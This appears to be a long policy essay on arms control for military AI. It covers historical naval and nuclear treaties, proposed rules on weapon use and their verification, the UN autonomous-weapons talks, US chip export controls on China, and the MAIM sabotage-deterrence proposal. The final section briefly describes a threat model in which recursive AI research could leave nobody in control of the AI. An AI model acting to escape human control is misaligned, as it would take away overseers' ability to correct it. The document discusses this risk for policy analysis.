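States have limited a visible stand-in for military power before. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited the tonnage of their fleets. The treaty, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of capital ships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. Capital ships were warships, other than aircraft carriers, that were over 10,000 tons or had guns larger than 8 inches. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons. The treaty also capped aircraft carriers and required each country to tell the others when it began a replacement ship and how large the ship would be.

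The limit worked on the ships it covered. The signatories scrapped dozens of them and, with a few exceptions, agreed to start no new ones for ten years. But the treaty did not limit the total tonnage of smaller warships, and the navies began a race to build cruisers just under the 10,000-ton limit for each ship. Official tonnage left out fuel, which helped the designers. The first American cruisers designed under the treaty carried ten 8-inch guns and officially displaced 9,100 tons, but more than 11,500 fully loaded. A count of training compute for a distilled model has a similar gap if it leaves out the compute used to train the stronger model it was distilled from. The powers met again in 1927 and 1930 to deal with cruisers. Japan then gave notice that it would leave, and the treaty lapsed at the end of 1936.

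Half a century later, American and Soviet negotiators counted missile silos and submarine launch tubes, which satellites could see. The 1972 interim agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) held the United States to 1,054 silos and the Soviet Union to 1,618, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*. It did not limit bombers or warheads. The United States had not added a missile launcher since 1967, but it was refitting its missiles to carry several warheads, each aimed at a different target (Federation of American Scientists, *SALT 1*), so the number of warheads kept rising. According to *Diverting the Arms Race*, a history published by the Wilson Center, President Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger hoped multiple warheads would restore American superiority, but they misjudged how soon the Soviet Union would have its own.

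A better algorithm lets the same chip do more, just as multiple warheads let a missile from one silo hit more targets. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the compute needed for a given result about sevenfold. Inspectors could not have detected this gain by counting chips.

The nuclear powers took 19 years to move from counting silos to counting warheads. START I limited each side to 1,600 missiles and bombers and to 6,000 warheads, with agreed rules for how many warheads each type of missile carried. The two sides checked the figures through inspections and regular exchanges of data. Its successor, New START, allowed 1,550 deployed warheads, according to the Arms Control Association, though it counted each bomber as one warhead however many it could carry. The negotiators of 1922 planned a conference after eight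 years to consider new technology. If algorithms keep improving threefold each year, the compute needed for a given ability would fall more than 6,000-fold over eight years.

Battleships and missile silos also had no civilian use. Merchant ships were the nearest thing to a dual-use technology in the 1922 treaty, which dealt with them in a single article. In peacetime, governments could strengthen the ships' decks to take guns of up to 6 inches but could make no other preparations to convert them into warships. A commercial data centre needs much less conversion for military use, and the Pentagon already has contracts with four companies that own such centres.

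## The case for limiting how military AI is used

Because a commercial data centre needs so little conversion to serve an army, some specialists would regulate how armed forces use AI and leave computing power unregulated. They think the harm comes from particular uses. A limit on chips would restrict a model that schedules fuel deliveries as much as one that selects houses to bomb, but it would not stop a drone that hunts people using a cheap computing module. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was also about two particular uses of Claude.

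Lamberth and Scharre compare AI to electricity. They argue that a treaty banning AI would resemble a 19th-century agreement to ban industrialization, which no state could have defined or realistically obeyed. States instead negotiated over particular products of industry, such as submarines, poison gas and exploding bullets, and did not restrict chemistry or the internal combustion engine. The leading powers met more than 15 times between 1868 and 1938, with mixed results. The failures had little to do with the generality of the technology, since submarines, for example, were easy to identify. Rules for submarines failed because a submarine that surfaced to warn a merchant ship, as the law required, was an easy target even for light guns.

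Lamberth and Scharre support both rules on use and controls on chips. Others can accept their account of the history and still conclude that it is better to start with rules on use.

### When states restrain themselves

In Lamberth and Scharre's framework, whether arms control succeeds depends on how much states want it and whether they can carry it out. States weigh a weapon's military value against its "horribleness", meaning the suffering, indiscriminate killing or instability it causes, and military value usually matters more. Nearly every state has renounced chemical weapons, but the nuclear powers have kept their far more horrible nuclear weapons because these are so much more useful to them.

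To carry out an agreement, countries need a clear rule, armed forces able to keep it, and some way to check on each other. It also helps if few countries are involved. The early ban on poison gas failed because it was unclear. It covered only gas released from projectiles, and at Ypres in 1915 Germany released chlorine from canisters. Poor control over armed forces can be just as damaging. Germany and Britain at first avoided bombing each other's cities in the Second World War, until German bombers strayed off course in August 1940 and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and the Blitz followed. An autonomous weapon that misidentified a target could also break an agreement without anyone having decided to break it.

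Fear of retaliation in kind seems to do more than legal force to make states respect limits on weapons. Binding treaties did not prevent gas warfare in the First World War, but the informal Missile Technology Control Regime has limited exports of certain missiles. Lamberth and Scharre cite the political scientist James Morrow, who studied 48 wars between 1900 and 1991 and found that violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other.

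The most encouraging precedent for a rule on use is the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers. It forbids lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness and sets no limit on a laser's power, so better lasers have not made it obsolete. The ban has held so far, but armies did not depend on blinding lasers and gave up little by renouncing them. AI that helps find targets would be much harder to restrict, because American forces already rely on it in a war and many countries can build or buy it. A promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches looks easier to obtain, because few countries would have to make it and hardly any government would want to break it, although compliance would be very hard to check.

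### A ban on small armed drones

The physical features best suited to a treaty, such as size, weight, range or payload, are easy to see and hard to change. Cold War negotiators used such features to limit missiles. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned whole classes of ground-launched missile, whatever warhead they carried, because a ban on the nuclear versions alone would have been harder to verify. As a result, the two sides also gave up conventional missiles that they had no particular wish to ban.

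Lamberth and Scharre's example of small drones that attack people in swarms follows the same logic. Suppose states feared only "smart" drones, which choose their own targets, and accepted "dumb" ones, which soldiers fly by remote control. To enforce a ban on smart drones, inspectors would have to examine the software in every drone, and do so again after every update. If states instead banned all armed drones under, say, 25 kilograms, inspectors would only need to weigh a drone and check its payload. Software updates would not affect whether a drone was legal, and a photograph of a small armed drone in flight would be evidence of a breach.

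A ban would still work to some extent if states built drones just over the weight limit, as navies once built cruisers just under theirs. A lorry with a five-tonne load could carry 2,500 drones of 2 kilograms but only 200 of 25 kilograms. Each heavier drone could do more damage, but there would be far fewer of them to hunt individual people.

A ban on small armed drones, though, would require armies to give up a very valuable weapon. Russia and Ukraine each build small drones by the million, mostly for human pilots, and an outnumbered army may value a cheap guided weapon more than anything else it can afford. Lamberth and Scharre note that a weapon is harder to ban once armies depend on it, and armies already depend on small armed drones. The ban would also be easier to evade than a limit on missiles. A drone's size is hard to change, but a soldier can attach a grenade to a civilian drone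 in minutes. Inspectors could confirm that an army had no small armed drones on the day of their visit, even if it was legally storing unarmed drones and grenades separately.

### Rules for behaviour at sea

Rules on visible behaviour require much less of armed forces. Lamberth and Scharre suggest an "international autonomous incidents agreement" for uncrewed vessels, modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, in which the American and Soviet navies promised to keep clear of each other's formations and not to simulate attacks. The new agreement could set how close an autonomous ship may come to another vessel and how an armed one must signal before it escalates. The rules would apply only to what a ship did, so each navy could write its own software, and the other side could record a breach on camera.

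The idea remains a proposal, but states could extend existing rules for crewed ships, the international collision regulations and the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, to uncrewed ones. Such an agreement would mainly prevent accidents in peacetime. A rival could learn little from a ship's good behaviour in peacetime about what it would do in a war, because a ship that had kept its distance for years could attack without warning after a change to its program.

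### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

The main effort to write binding rules takes place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty that includes the laser ban. Any of its 128 member states can block a decision. A Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) has prepared draft wording. In its *Rolling text* (2025), the group provisionally agreed to describe such a weapon as one that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. Because this description is based on what the weapon does, it can apply to a drone with one small chip as easily as to a system run from a data centre.

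In October 2026 Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations that would produce a draft treaty on AI weapons in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee, suggested 2028 instead, with 15 days of negotiation each year. Magnus Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports that 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject on 29 October. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty.

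The convention's review conference opened on 16 November and ended in the early hours of 21 November without a mandate to negotiate legal rules on AI weapons. According to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, the text at around two in the morning still called on states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, the text said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

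The experts have until the end of 2028 to draft an instrument, and states will decide only afterward whether it should be binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia maintained that the laws of war already cover autonomous weapons. In *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, the Stop Killer Robots campaign counts a majority of states in favor, but JURIST describes the 98 as states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one.

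Opinions differ on how bad the outcome was. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called it a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the secretary-general had wanted a binding deal in 2026, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). A weapon is easier to ban before armies come to rely on it. Activists told the Associated Press, which wrote the story, that drones have already struck targets independently in a few conflicts but that no army has deployed them widely. That could change during two more years of drafting. In *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement issued midway through the conference, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) urged states to act now to preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force.

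Løvold concludes that states serious about a treaty must pursue it elsewhere. Supporters of the bans on landmines and cluster munitions did that in 1997 and 2008, and neither ban provides for routine inspections. But the United States, Russia and China never joined either one. A treaty on autonomous weapons without those three would bind the countries that joined and might make the weapons disreputable, but it would not directly restrain the armed forces that rivals most fear.

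### Voluntary declarations

Governments have found it easier to agree on principles. In February 2023 the US State Department launched a non-binding political declaration on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy. It asks states to test their systems, train the people who use them and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not. Lamberth and Scharre expected such statements to shape other countries' views rather than constrain their programmes.

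The United States and China, the two countries that matter most, have stopped endorsing the outcomes of the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Both backed the closing statement of the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. China did not endorse the outcome in Seoul in 2024, though the United States did. Neither endorsed the outcome in Spain in February 2026, where only 35 of the 85 countries present signed.

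### Washington and Beijing

In Lima in November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House announced this, and the Chinese government's summary of the meeting included it. The statement did not cover conventional weapons and included no way to verify compliance.

After President Trump received Xi in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to create a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). China's foreign ministry also said that they would sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. The value of these confidence-building measures depends on details that neither side has settled in public. Berkowitz (2026),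 in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it isn't clear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. Governments would want to know both before an accident happens, such as a drone malfunctioning near a rival's ship.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI, according to a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent described the understanding in two ways, saying that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the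 Trump administration's preferred term for AI.

The first version could rule out a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles without waiting for an order, while the second would permit almost everything armies do now. The American attack on Iran would have satisfied the second version because a president ordered the attack, regardless of how software helped choose the thousands of targets that followed.

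Bessent cited no written text, and the Reuters story contains no Chinese confirmation. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability". EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi called for keeping AI under human control, which fits Bessent's account but is much more general. Trump opposed global rules for AI at the same gathering. The Lima statement is therefore the firmer commitment, since both governments put it in writing, while the Shenzhen understanding so far rests on one American official's description.

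None of these instruments limits an input to AI, so a government could honour all of them and still double its stock of chips every year. That makes them easier to accept than a ceiling on compute, but it also means that a state that broke its promise would already have everything it needed.

### After the inspectors leave

The main objection to rules on use is that an army can change a weapon's software as soon as the inspectors have left. Lamberth and Scharre consider inspections a weak option until someone solves this problem. They suggest putting the permitted software in read-only memory, which the army could not rewrite, or fitting weapons with devices that report any change. The second idea could backfire in a crisis, because a rival might mistake a reported bug fix for preparation for an attack.

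The most detailed reply is Matthew Mittelsteadt's *AI Verification* (2021), written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Mittelsteadt notes that a weapon is a collection of subsystems, such as navigation, communications and firing. To check that a drone cannot fire without a human, inspectors need to see only the part that releases the weapon and trace where its orders come from. He calls this part a "verification zone". Everything else can stay secret, as long as inspectors assume it contains AI.

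A checkpoint sits between the two parts. It is a short program that every order to the weapon must pass through. It might accept target coordinates from an AI navigator but reject any order to fire that doesn't come from the human operator. Inspectors could read and understand such a program, which they could not do with a large AI model.

To detect later tampering, the inspectors could keep a cryptographic hash of the checkpoint, a short code computed from its software. Mittelsteadt shows that the Book of Genesis, nearly 40,000 words, reduces to a hash of 64 characters. Changing even one letter would produce a completely different hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the text. On their next visit, the inspectors would compute the hash again. A match would show that the software is unchanged without revealing how it works.

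A hash shows that software has changed but not why. Hashing all of a weapon's software would be nearly useless, particularly in an army that wants new AI models within 30 days of their release, because every update would look like a possible breach. Hashing only a checkpoint would work better, since a program that does so little should rarely need changing. Inspectors would still have to confirm that the software they hashed was the software controlling the weapon.

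Mittelsteadt's other idea, a sensor that picks up the faint radio emissions of a working processor, could help with that. The sensor would learn the weapon's normal pattern and report departures from it, without reading any code. In Pentagon-funded research, a similar method detected malicious software more than 99% of the time. Battlefield conditions are much harder, because wear, radar and jamming alter or obscure the signal. Inspectors could also look for AI chips in the firing system. But Mittelsteadt concedes that small drones may run AI on ordinary processors, so this check is weakest for the weapons in the earlier example.

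Most existing weapons lack such clean divisions, so armies would have to redesign them, and they would have a strong reason not to. A drone that can fire only on a human's order becomes harmless when an enemy jams its radio link, which is why Ukraine and Russia put computers on their drones. A checkpoint would remove the advantage those computers provide.

Verification does not have to be perfect, however. Mittelsteadt borrows a standard from the American arms negotiator Paul Nitze, who asked only that a state detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond. By that standard, verification could miss one altered drone but would have to catch an update to 10,000 of them. That may be difficult, because an army could send the update within hours and its rival might learn of it only when the attack began. But the army would probably want to test the banned mode and train with it first,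 which would give intelligence services something to look for.

Inspecting a weapon cannot reveal how people at a headquarters use AI. Lamberth and Scharre acknowledge that a rival could not see a state's limits on AI in nuclear command. Even a record of each human approval would not show whether an officer had studied the recommendation or just clicked to approve it.

Supporters of limits can argue that leaders will largely keep a promise of human control over nuclear weapons without outside enforcement, because they don't want a machine to start a nuclear war on their behalf. But in the 1980s the Soviet Union automated part of its launch process with a secret system called Perimeter, because its leaders feared that a surprise attack would kill them before they could retaliate. Self-interest is an even weaker guarantee in conventional war. Having an officer examine every proposed target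 slows strikes, and a commander who suspects that the enemy has stopped checking will be tempted to stop too.

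## The case for outbuilding rivals and denying them chips

If an army can secretly break a promise about how it uses AI, its rivals may prefer to rely on their own strength. American policy since 2022 has largely followed that reasoning, aiming to build AI faster than China does and to keep the best chips out of Chinese hands. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that in technologies such as advanced chips "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible". The Trump administration has loosened some controls and tightened others but kept the same aim. In November 2026 Bessent said that American laboratories needed to stay ahead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, AsiaOne reported.

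### A lead that might last

The argument for this policy has roughly four premises:

1. A rival could break a limit on military AI without anyone noticing, so limits would bind only the states that keep their word.
2. A lead in AI brings a military advantage, and the advantage may last.
3. Staying ahead in AI requires more compute than the rival has.
4. Keeping chips from a rival's companies also slows its armed forces.

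The difficulty of inspecting software supports the first premise, but the premise is weaker for chips, because inspectors may be able to count them if they are scarce and bulky enough for Washington to withhold. Smugglers also evade denial. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, acknowledged to senators in December 2026 that smugglers take computers containing its chips into China, as Faisal reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026).

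The case depends mostly on the second premise, since a brief lead would hardly be worth the hostility it causes. Dario Amodei of Anthropic defended that premise in a January 2025 essay on export controls. He wrote that if China could not get millions of chips, the United States and its allies might for a time be the only ones with the most powerful models. Because AI can help build better AI, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage", though he said it was unclear whether the lead would last. He also feared that if the two countries had equally good AI, China would put more of its talent and money into military uses. Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories, so it stands to gain from the policy.

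In the records that Pilz, Sanders and colleagues collected, the United States had about 75% of the computing performance in early 2025 and China 15%, a fivefold gap. If both countries' training runs grow fourfold a year, the pace that Sastry and colleagues reported, and their algorithms improve threefold a year, the combined gain is twelvefold a year. By this rough calculation, China would reach any given American level about eight months late. The research group Epoch AI compared the models themselves and found that China's had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023. The close match is partly luck, because the records cover only a fraction of the world's AI compute and no laboratory uses a whole country's chips.

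A steady fivefold advantage in chips probably gives a lead of several months. That lead would be durable in Amodei's sense only if the gap widened, or if AI sped up research so much that eight months became decisive. The armed forces would also have to put the better models into use before they gained any advantage, and the American services' slow software approvals could use up most of a seven-month lead.

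### How the controls work

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) introduced the first broad controls in October 2022 to restrict China's access to advanced computing "for its military modernization". It said China was using advanced computers to make military decisions, planning and logistics faster and more accurate, to improve autonomous systems for radar and jamming, and to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. The controls also cover foreign products made with certain American technology, including many chips.

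Denying China chips amounts to a one-sided arms limit. China never agreed to it, the United States accepts no ceiling in return, and nobody inspects Chinese military sites. Washington can therefore impose the limit without negotiating, but it learns much less about what China has than a treaty partner would.

The bureau decides which chips to restrict using total processing performance (TPP), a chip's speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800. The 2022 rule restricted chips that scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections, and sold it legally in China until the bureau dropped the connection test a year later. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had about 15% of the H100's speed but faster memory. That made it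 poor for training but good for inference, in which a chip spends much of its time fetching parameters from memory.

A company that wants to sell a restricted chip to China needs a licence, which officials normally refused under the 2022 rule. President Trump partly reversed this policy for Nvidia's H200, an H100 with more and faster memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in January, allows case-by-case review for chips with a performance score below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 qualifies for this review, although its score is more than three times the old limit. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips do not qualify.

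The January rule also caps sales of each product to China at half the amount shipped to customers in the United States. The cap resembles the Washington Naval Treaty's ratios, except that one side set it and can change it alone. It rises whenever American companies buy more, so it protects a relative lead without setting a fixed ceiling on Chinese compute. An American laboratory must test the chips in the United States before they go to China. According to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), sending them through the country also let the government collect a 25% tariff.

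Sellers must confirm that the chips will not go to restricted military, military-intelligence or weapons-related users, according to *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff. The bureau names such organisations on its Entity List, and the 2022 rule tightened restrictions on 28 Chinese ones already listed. The bureau linked four of these to supercomputers believed to be used for nuclear weapons work. But it conceded that military-civil fusion makes military users harder to identify, so it also controlled the chips for all of China. The PLA also has many newer suppliers with no declared state ownership, which makes identifying military users harder still.

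### Renting chips abroad

Controls on shipments did not stop Chinese companies from using restricted chips over the internet. They could rent time in a Malaysian data centre, for example, without importing anything. In November 2026, the government issued a rule to close this gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule.

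The rule took effect on 19 November. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The restriction also covers chips already abroad if their owner resells them or starts using them for such customers. Data centres already serving Chinese companies on that scale have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, though many American-owned operations there are exempt.

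Twelve million TPP is about 760 H100s. At the speed Meta sustained, that many chips would need more than ten years to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP, so the threshold is low enough to keep Chinese laboratories from training frontier models in any one foreign data centre. It is less of an obstacle to running a model. The Pentagon's GenAI.mil, for example, might need between 140 and 1,400 H100s. Morrison Foerster adds that data centres count together only if they are linked, so a customer could rent smaller amounts of computing power in several places. Other American rules restrict military customers of any size, but an operator can apply them only if it knows whom its customer is working for.

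American officials have tolerated small quantities of chips before. President Biden's last chip rule, which the November rule formally rescinded, let ordinary foreign buyers import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, because such quantities were considered too small to pose a significant security risk, according to a summary by the law firm Kelley Drye (2025). The allowance did not cover China, but the reasoning shows that officials were thinking about frontier laboratories. An army that wants office assistants or targeting software could make substantial use of 1,700 H100s.

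### The H200 licences and the bills in Congress

Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed data-centre products from the H200's generation in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, and then stopped. Colette Kress, who was interim chief executive between Huang's resignation in November and his return, announced the halt without giving a reason (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). Three days later Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders" from Chinese companies trying to build "their own chip stack". The orders were not trivial, though they may have been few compared with what Washington was willing to license. At roughly $31,000 per chip, the price implied by Scher and colleagues' figures, $2.4 billion would buy more than 75,000 chips, or somewhat fewer if the sum included other equipment.

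Beijing had its own reasons to discourage buyers. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking and remote shutdown features in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that the chip had any. A government that fears such features is unlikely to want its army or its military suppliers to rely on American chips, even when Washington allows the sale.

Congress may soon make the controls stricter and harder for a president to relax. By 9 December, the House's final version of the annual defence bill contained three export-control measures, and Congress was on track to pass the bill within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). Nvidia, with White House support, had defeated a similar measure the year before.

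| Measure | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, restrict remote access, and give Congress 30 days to stop other advanced-chip licences |
| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad |
| MATCH Act | Restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines from ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, with 150 days for allied governments to align their own rules |

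Faisal notes that negotiators softened the last of the three measures, so ASML could still service restricted machines in China with American permission. The company expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue this year, so the Dutch government has a commercial reason to resist anything stricter.

### Effects on China's AI industry

The controls have made advanced chips scarcer in China. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that money had never been his company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was. China's own factories have not filled the gap. Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Ren Zhengfei, Huawei's founder, said the same month that its chips were a generation behind American ones and that it made up for this by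 connecting many of them. Bessent's later judgement that China is "probably many years behind" sounds harsher, but both he and Ren had reasons to slant their assessments.

Chinese laboratories have kept releasing strong models despite the controls. DeepSeek reported that it trained V3, the model behind its breakthrough of January 2025, on 2,048 of the H800s that Nvidia had designed to fit the first rule. With 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, half as much as the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example. DeepSeek used chips that a better-drafted rule would have stopped, so V3 is weak evidence about what Chinese companies could do without such chips. Opponents of the controls nevertheless cite it as proof that the controls failed.

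Nobody can say exactly how much of the present gap the controls caused, because American companies were also spending far more on data centres and might have pulled ahead in compute anyway. The lag in Chinese models is also shorter than one might expect from a fivefold shortage of chips, partly because Chinese laboratories can study published research and distil stronger models.

### Effects on the Chinese military

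There is much less evidence about the PLA. No public source shows that the controls have delayed or weakened a particular Chinese weapon or command system. Reuters found traces of Nvidia and Huawei hardware among military researchers and suppliers, but these do not show whether the PLA is short of chips.

There is good reason to doubt that a chip shortage would constrain the PLA much. A government with too few chips can decide who gets them, and its army is likely to have priority. Suppose the PLA wanted a chatbot service as large as GenAI.mil and needed 1,400 H100s to run it. If a Huawei chip did half the work of an H100, the PLA would need 2,800, which is less than 2% of the output Kessler estimated for 2025. Adapting an existing model takes even less computing power, as the Llama project showed, and the small computers on drones fall far below the thresholds. The shortage would therefore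 fall mainly on Chinese companies and universities.

The controls restrict a whole country's industry to try to slow its army, which is almost the opposite of what Fujimoto and Benz propose.

Supporters can reply that the PLA's needs will grow. It buys models from Chinese laboratories, so their delay affects it too, and in cyber operations an eight-month-old model may miss flaws that a newer one finds. In a war, the PLA might want to run hundreds of thousands of agents, and a national chip shortage could then affect it directly. Nuclear weapons design, one of the uses named in the 2022 rule, also requires large computers. These are reasons to expect some effect on the PLA, but mostly in the future.

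### Would China have built its own chips anyway?

Huang has long argued that the controls give China's chipmakers a protected market. In April 2026 he called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country", as quoted by Technopolis News. He has a commercial interest, but his argument is plausible. A Chinese company that cannot count on buying from Nvidia has to pay for Huawei's chips and write software for them, which helps Huawei improve both.

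Supporters of the controls answer that Beijing was already seeking self-sufficiency. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014, eight years before the first broad controls, and would probably favour Huawei even if Nvidia could sell freely. They also point out that demand alone cannot produce the best chips. ASML has never been allowed to ship its extreme-ultraviolet machines to China, so Chinese factories have had to use older equipment. On this view, controls on machines matter more than controls on chips because they limit what China can make as well as what it can buy.

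Both sides could be right, because denying China chips probably reduces its compute now and strengthens its incentive to replace foreign suppliers later. If China did replace them, any future agreement would also be harder to verify, because inspectors could no longer learn how many chips China had by watching factories in Taiwan and South Korea.

### How the policy looks from Beijing

Chinese officials say the controls are an attempt to hold their country back. In July 2026, Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington, said the United States should stop "politicising, weaponising and ideologising" trade and technology (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). China had already opposed "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" in its Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of principles from October 2023. Beijing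 has an interest in buying the chips, and it also restricts exports when that suits it.

American wording makes the Chinese complaint easier to believe. The January rule cites a need to maintain "technological superiority", and Sullivan set no upper limit on the lead he wanted. A Chinese planner could reasonably read this as preparation for dominance and spend more on military AI in response. Defenders of the policy reply that the PLA had made "intelligentised" warfare its goal by 2019, well before the controls, so forgoing them would not have led China to hold back on weapons. That timing shows the controls did not start the programme, but they may still have enlarged it.

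Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister who now works on AI governance at Tsinghua University, also criticised the effects of this rivalry. She said before the Paris AI summit of February 2025 that worsening relations with the United States were damaging cooperation on AI risks. Her concern applies particularly to verification, because a government that expects Washington to use whatever it learns to improve its blockade will be reluctant to admit inspectors or register its chips.

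### Chips as a bargaining tool

Some supporters of denial think it makes an agreement more likely. In an October 2024 essay, Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies should first gain a clear advantage, partly by blocking adversaries' access to chips, and then offer other countries a share of AI's benefits in return for support. A narrower bargain would offer China advanced chips in exchange for inspections and a ceiling on military compute. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons similarly accept inspections and gain access to peaceful nuclear technology. If China cheated, suppliers could cut off new chips without having to sabotage or seize anything.

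This is the best reason for a supporter of arms control to favour the controls, but it depends on Washington being willing to trade them away. So far it has traded them for other things. In November 2025 the government suspended for one year a rule that extended its blacklists to affiliates of listed companies, in exchange for China suspending new export restrictions on rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics (Blank Rome, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10*, 2025). The H200 licences brought in tariff revenue. Neither deal limited anyone's military AI. If Congress writes the ban on Blackwell chips into law, China will find it more credible, but for at least 18 months a president would have less freedom to offer those chips in return for inspections.

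The threat to cut off supplies would also work only for the United States. China cannot stop TSMC from serving American companies without blockading or attacking Taiwan, so it would need another way to punish an American breach, most obviously withholding rare earths. The American threat will weaken as Huawei's chips improve and China's own production grows, because China will have less to lose from a cut-off.

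## The case for deterring a rival's AI build-up by threat of sabotage

Only the United States can threaten to cut off a rival's chips, but either side can threaten to sabotage the other's data centres. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a form of deterrence based on that threat, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang now leads AI at Meta. Under MAIM, if a state bids for sole control of overwhelmingly powerful AI, its rivals disable the project before it succeeds, and expecting this should deter the state from trying.

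Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, they argue that it could quickly turn a small lead into an overwhelming one and produce weapons that undermine a rival's nuclear deterrent. It could also end with nobody in control of the AI. Rivals would want to stop the project in either case, and they could not rely on the winner's promise to use its power peacefully.

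MAIM would affect much less of military AI than the other three policies. Its most likely target is a company's frontier project, and the threat would not restrict drones, targeting software or office assistants. Fujimoto and Benz still call it a prominent example of military AI arms control, because their definition includes limits on AI that endangers the global balance of power.

### From spying to strikes

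A state would start by spying on its rival's AI projects. If it found a dangerous one, it could move to covert sabotage, then open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres, and finally hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Strategists call such a sequence an escalation ladder. Starting with the milder steps gives the rival a chance to back down.

Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend several measures to keep the standoff stable. Governments would discuss which AI projects they would not tolerate and how they might respond. They would build data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and avoid fortifying them so heavily that a rival had to choose between missiles and doing nothing. Inspections, perhaps assisted by AI, would help distinguish a data centre used in a bid for dominance from one that runs consumer chatbots.

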